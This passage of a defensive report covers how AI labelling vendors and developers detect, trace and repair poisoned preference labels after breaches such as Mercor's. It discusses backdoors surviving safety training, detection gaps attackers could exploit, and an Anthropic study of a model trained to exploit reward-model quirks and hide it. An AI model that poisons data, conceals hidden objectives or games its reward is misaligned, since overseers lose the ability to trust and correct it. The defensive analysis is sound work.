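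None of these arrangements lets an assessor block a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Developers therefore still need an internal approver who can block a release, and that person should have to respond to the assessors' findings in writing.

### How assessors become targets

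None of the published accounts describes an attack on an embedded assessor. But the new arrangements give a few people at small organisations access to some of the most valuable information in the industry. Anthropic has given six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. An attacker who can't get past Anthropic's defences could try METR's email, a personal phone or a shared office instead. Draft reports are also valuable, because they may describe faults the company hasn't fixed.

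Impersonation may be even easier. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk, so a message that appears to come from METR could persuade someone to send confidential files. OpenAI's list of approved employees makes this harder, but it also limits what assessors can learn. A company could get most of the security benefit with less control over assessors by letting them speak to anyone, but only through accounts and rooms it has verified.

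Assessors should keep sensitive evidence on the company's managed computers and use hardware keys for their own organisation's accounts as well. They also need protection from the company they are assessing. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could use them to exclude its toughest critics. The company should give the board committee its reasons for any refusal, and the assessor should be free to publish how many people the company turned down.

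## Finding a compromise and repairing the damage

The best-documented break-in at a labelling vendor happened at Mercor in March 2026. It exposed workers' personal data and possibly clients' training secrets. Mercor has published nothing about whether the intruder changed any of its data, which is what matters most to anyone using that data. A vendor can determine this only if it kept the right records before the break-in.

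### What happened at Mercor

Mercor used LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. An attacker obtained the credentials for publishing new versions of it, probably through an earlier attack on a security scanner called Trivy. On 24 March the attacker uploaded two malicious versions, which stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions searched any computer that installed them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent any they found to the attacker.

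Those 40 minutes led to several days of access. In a June letter to affected workers, Mercor wrote that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data from them. Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed responsibility and published samples. The samples appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

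According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the gang's claims and the court filings together describe about four terabytes of stolen data. About three terabytes were recorded interviews and identity documents, and the rest was mostly source code and a user database. Mercor's account in its closing statement (2026) is much milder.

| Question | Mercor, June 2026 | Hackers, plaintiffs and press |
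|---|---|---|
| How much data? | No figure | About four terabytes |
| How many people? | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 |
| What about clients? | "Very limited" impact | Possibly labelling rules and training methods |
| Effect on business? | All frontier labs increased their work | The breach cost it Meta |

The second row may not be a real disagreement, since 40,000 people are less than 1% of five million. The last row is harder to reconcile. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described Meta as a lost customer. Meta may have returned without announcing it, or Mercor may not count it as a frontier lab.

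Contractors began suing on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four class actions that month in one California federal court, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven in total by 23 April. The suits allege that the breach exposed job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers, all of which vendors collect to catch impostors.

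The stolen information may also have helped with a later intrusion. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering to only about 40 companies, members of a private Discord chat gained access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location partly by using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

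### Whether anyone changed the labels

There is no public evidence that the intruder at Mercor altered a label, a rubric or a gold answer, or that anyone could have detected such a change. Mercor's closing statement and its letter to workers discuss data that the intruder saw or downloaded, and neither mentions altered data.

The intruder was probably after money, and Mercor says many customers work on their own platforms, which would put much of their data out of the intruder's reach. But the poisoned library collected database passwords, and a password that lets someone read a table often lets them change it too.

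To rule this out, Mercor would have to compare its data as it stood on 30 March with a copy from before 24 March that was stored where the stolen passwords didn't work. It may have done so privately. American breach laws require companies to tell people about exposed personal information, but not to announce that training data was altered, so we can infer little from Mercor's silence.

### Scale AI's open documents

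Instructions can be exposed without any hacking. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through public Google Docs. Its reporters opened 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages and including manuals marked confidential. Anyone with the link could read the documents and edit some of them. Other files listed contractors' private email addresses and named people suspected of cheating, information a phisher or blackmailer could use.

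Scale AI said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing. Nobody has reported any tampering, but a stranger with one of the editable links had much the same power as a corrupted team lead.

Google Docs keeps old versions of a file, so Scale AI could probably have found a malicious edit. Finding out who made it would have been harder, because the version history lists people who aren't signed in as anonymous. Finding the labels it affected would have been harder still, unless each label was stored with the version of the instructions the rater was following.

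### What to record beforehand

Both cases suggest what a vendor should store with every label:

| Record | What an investigator can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Rater's account and its last identity check | Who probably gave the label |
| Device and login session | Whether someone else was using the account |
| Time, and which answer appeared first | Whether the label falls in the suspect period, and whether the rater always clicked the same side |
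| Version of the instructions and gold questions | Whether a tampered rule affected it |
| Every later change, and who made it | Whether someone altered it in storage |
| Every training run that used it | Which models need checking |

The last row is the one vendors are most likely to lack, because the developer does the training. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep a list of label batches for each run and to give the vendor a code for each one. The developer doesn't have to reveal anything else about the model.

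Records are of little use if the intruder can edit them too. A simple protection is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each night the vendor calculates a hash from that day's labels plus the previous night's hash, and sends it to the client. Changing an old label would then change every later hash, so the recalculated hashes wouldn't match the client's copies, which the intruder can't reach. At a kilobyte per label, the example programme's full record would take up only about 200 megabytes.

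The hashes prove only that a label hasn't changed since the rater gave it, so a label from a bribed rater or a stolen account still passes the check.

The records also contain personal data that a thief could use, so the vendor can replace names and device details with codes and keep the key to those codes in a separate system. It should keep the coded records for as long as anyone uses a model trained on the labels, which may be much longer than the job lasted.

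### Freezing the account and setting the dates

When an account looks suspicious, the vendor should suspend it, end its open sessions and copy its records before any cleanup begins. The vendor shouldn't delete the account, because the evidence is attached to it. If the rater may be innocent, the vendor should continue average pay during the investigation.

Suspending one account can warn a broker who controls 40. If the account belongs to an ordinary rater, the vendor can leave it active for a day or two, keep its new labels out of training, and look for other accounts linked to it by device or payment details. The vendor can then freeze the whole group at once. A team lead or database administrator could do too much damage in that time, so they should lose access immediately.

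If the attacker got in through a stolen key, the vendor has to replace every key the attacker might have seen, because any key it misses could let the attacker back in. LiteLLM told users to treat all the credentials on an affected computer as compromised.

The suspect period should start at the last moment the vendor can show that the rightful owner was using the account. If a rater passed a surprise face check on 1 May and failed one on 1 June, all the labels from May are suspect. If the owner was renting the account out and passing the checks for someone else, the period starts at the first login from the second person's device. Companies have some incentive to choose a late date. In the Coinbase case, the company's start date was three months later than the one the customers' lawyers gave. If the earlier date was right, an investigation that relied on the company's date could miss all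 the damage done in those three months.

### How many labels to check again

A single rater in the example programme supplied 200 labels. Rechecking all of them takes ten hours at three minutes each and costs $150 at $15 an hour, so there is no reason to check only a sample. A sample makes sense for a broker's 8,000 labels, which would take 400 hours to recheck.

Suppose that on clear-cut comparisons, careful raters choose the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the vendor wants to know whether the suspect labels are wrong 5% of the time. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k wrong labels in a random sample of n is

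P(k wrong) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The vendor has to choose a sample size and the number of errors that will trigger an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm at most 5% of the time and wants to catch a 5% error rate at least 90% of the time, the smallest sample that works is 132 labels, with an alarm at four or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of four or more errors in 132 labels |
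|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

Checking 132 labels takes less than seven hours at the normal pace, or 33 hours if experts spend 15 minutes on each.

The calculation assumes the vendor knows that its normal error rate is 1%. If it doesn't know the rate, it has to measure it on labels from similar accounts that nobody suspects, and then it needs about 310 labels from each group. Mixing the two groups also keeps the people checking from knowing which labels are under suspicion. They shouldn't see the original verdicts either.

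Close comparisons are much harder to investigate. If honest raters are wrong 20% of the time and the suspects 24%, the gap is still four points, but detecting it as reliably takes about 900 labels, even when the vendor knows the honest error rate exactly. An attacker who slants only close comparisons may leave too little evidence to be caught this way.

A random sample can also miss an attack on one subject. Suppose a corrupted team lead has slanted a quarter of the team's 250 medical labels. That adds only 1.25 percentage points to the error rate across the team's 5,000 labels, and a random sample of 132 of them would raise the alarm about a third of the time. A sample of 132 of the medical labels alone would contain more than 30 slanted ones and would almost certainly reveal the attack. The vendor should therefore take a separate sample from each subject an attacker might target.

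The direction of the errors is also informative, because a tired rater makes mistakes in both directions. If a rater makes eight errors in comparisons involving the same company's product, all eight would favour it by chance about once in 256 times.

### Training with and without the suspect labels

Bad labels don't always change the model, so the next step is to find out whether these did. The developer trains one model without the 8,000 suspect labels and another without 8,000 labels chosen at random from the same subjects, then compares the two. The developer removes the same number from both because removing any 8,000 labels will change a model slightly.

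Training results also depend on chance, through the order of the data and the random starting settings, so it would help to train three models with the suspect labels and three without. If all three models trained without the labels praise a certain company less than all three trained with them, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

Starting with the reward models takes the least effort. The developer can score a large set of answers with both versions and read the answers whose scores differ most. This may reveal which subject the attacker targeted without anyone having to guess it. It won't reveal a secret trigger unless the trigger appears in the set, and the suspect prompts are the best place to look for one.

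Six full training runs of a leading commercial model would be far too expensive, so the developer would have to use smaller models. The results could be falsely reassuring, because Sanderson and colleagues found that a small model can resist an attack that works on larger ones.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Sometimes the investigation runs in the other direction. The developer sees the model do something strange and wants to know which labels caused it.

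Influence functions, the best-known tool for this, estimate without retraining how much a particular answer would change if one training example counted for slightly more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, which showed that the calculation was feasible but not that the estimates were right. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on tasks that included finding harmful examples and backdoors in the training data, and found that it performed poorly in most settings.

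Results for preference labels look better. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues planted biased labels that favoured longer or more flattering answers, then used influence functions on the reward model to find them. This worked better than several simpler detectors. They used a small set of trusted labels as examples of unbiased judgement, and an investigator would need one too. Attackers who choose their labels carefully would probably be harder to catch, as they were for the label-removal defence described earlier.

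Tracing can work very well in simpler systems. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one observed failure and repeatedly discards groups of training examples that can't explain it. On image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found almost 97% of all the poisoned examples. Nobody seems to have matched this on a large language model trained with RLHF.

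Investigators with good access can find out what is wrong with a model even without a perfect tool. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit a reward model's quirks and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. A vendor's client is often closer to the fourth team, since it may hold the labels but not the records behind them.

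Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can look for backdoors without knowing the trigger, partly because poisoned models tend to leak the text used to poison them. The scanner needs access to the model's internals, and it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. It would probably miss a trigger that makes a model's answers slightly favor one company.

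### Removing the damage

Once a developer knows that certain labels are bad, it has four main options.

| Repair | Time and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the previous model | Hours, if the developer saved it | The previous model may have learned from bad labels too |
| Drop the labels and retrain from a copy saved before they came in | Repeats part of post-training | Loses some good labels |
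| Train the current model further on corrected labels | Fairly cheap | Can hide a backdoor without removing it |
| Unlearning | Fairly cheap | Often fails against poisoning |

The ideal repair would be unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a generous amount of computing power.

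Unlearned material can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models that still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When they stored the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. A developer could therefore test the full model, find no sign of the unlearned material, and release a compressed version that reveals it.

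A more promising approach is to train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that this resisted relearning about as well as training from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. But the experiments removed abilities such as arithmetic, so they don't establish that the method would remove a trigger planted by an attacker.

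Further training has a poor record against backdoors as well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic applied standard safety training to models with planted backdoors, and the backdoors survived, as the dormant one did in Sanderson and colleagues' tests.

Retraining from a clean saved copy is therefore the repair to plan for, and going back to the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, keeps users safe in the meantime. Replacing the labels is much cheaper than retraining. It would cost the example programme $6,000 to replace a broker's 8,000 labels, so arguing over which were given honestly is rarely worth the time. The developer also has to check anything made with the damaged model, such as answers it wrote that were used to train a newer one.

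### Rehearsing the response

A vendor can test its records by picking a random label from last year and asking staff to identify the account that created it, the version of the instructions that applied, and every model that used it. If that takes a week, responding to a real attack will take much longer.

A fuller test puts fake attackers into the workforce. The example programme could hire ten outside testers as raters, tell them to slant their labels on one subject, and measure how many of them its staff find and how long that takes. The testers' labels must never reach a real model, so the platform should divert them automatically. The client should also know about the test in advance.

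Tests on people can go badly wrong when the wrong people give permission. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel under false names to see whether the reviewers would notice. The university's ethics board decided that this wasn't research on people, but the reviewers strongly disagreed. The project banned the university in 2021, and volunteers rechecked more than 400 of its earlier changes, most of which were fine. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two security testers inside a courthouse. The state's court officials had hired them, but nobody had told the county. Labelling can also involve several organisations. A developer may hire a vendor that works through a subsidiary, so all three should agree to a test in writing.

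The tests also need to be fair to staff. Raters should know when they sign up that tests happen, though not when, and nobody should lose pay or a project for failing one. Some bait should be off limits, including fake bribes. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent staff a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and it had to apologise. Offering a fake bribe to someone on $2 an hour would be crueller, and it could push an honest person into something they would never otherwise have done. The vendor can test its reporting system without tempting anybody by asking a volunteer to report an invented offer and tracking what happens to the report.

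If the staff catch all ten fake attackers, the true miss rate for attackers of that kind could still be as high as 26%. Catching thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. The result applies only to the attacks the testers tried. A team that catches ten people slanting medical answers hasn't shown that it would notice a secret trigger, an edit in the database or a patient rater who tampers only with close comparisons. The testers should choose the subject and the method themselves, because staff who design both the attack and the defence will mostly test for attacks they have already thought of.
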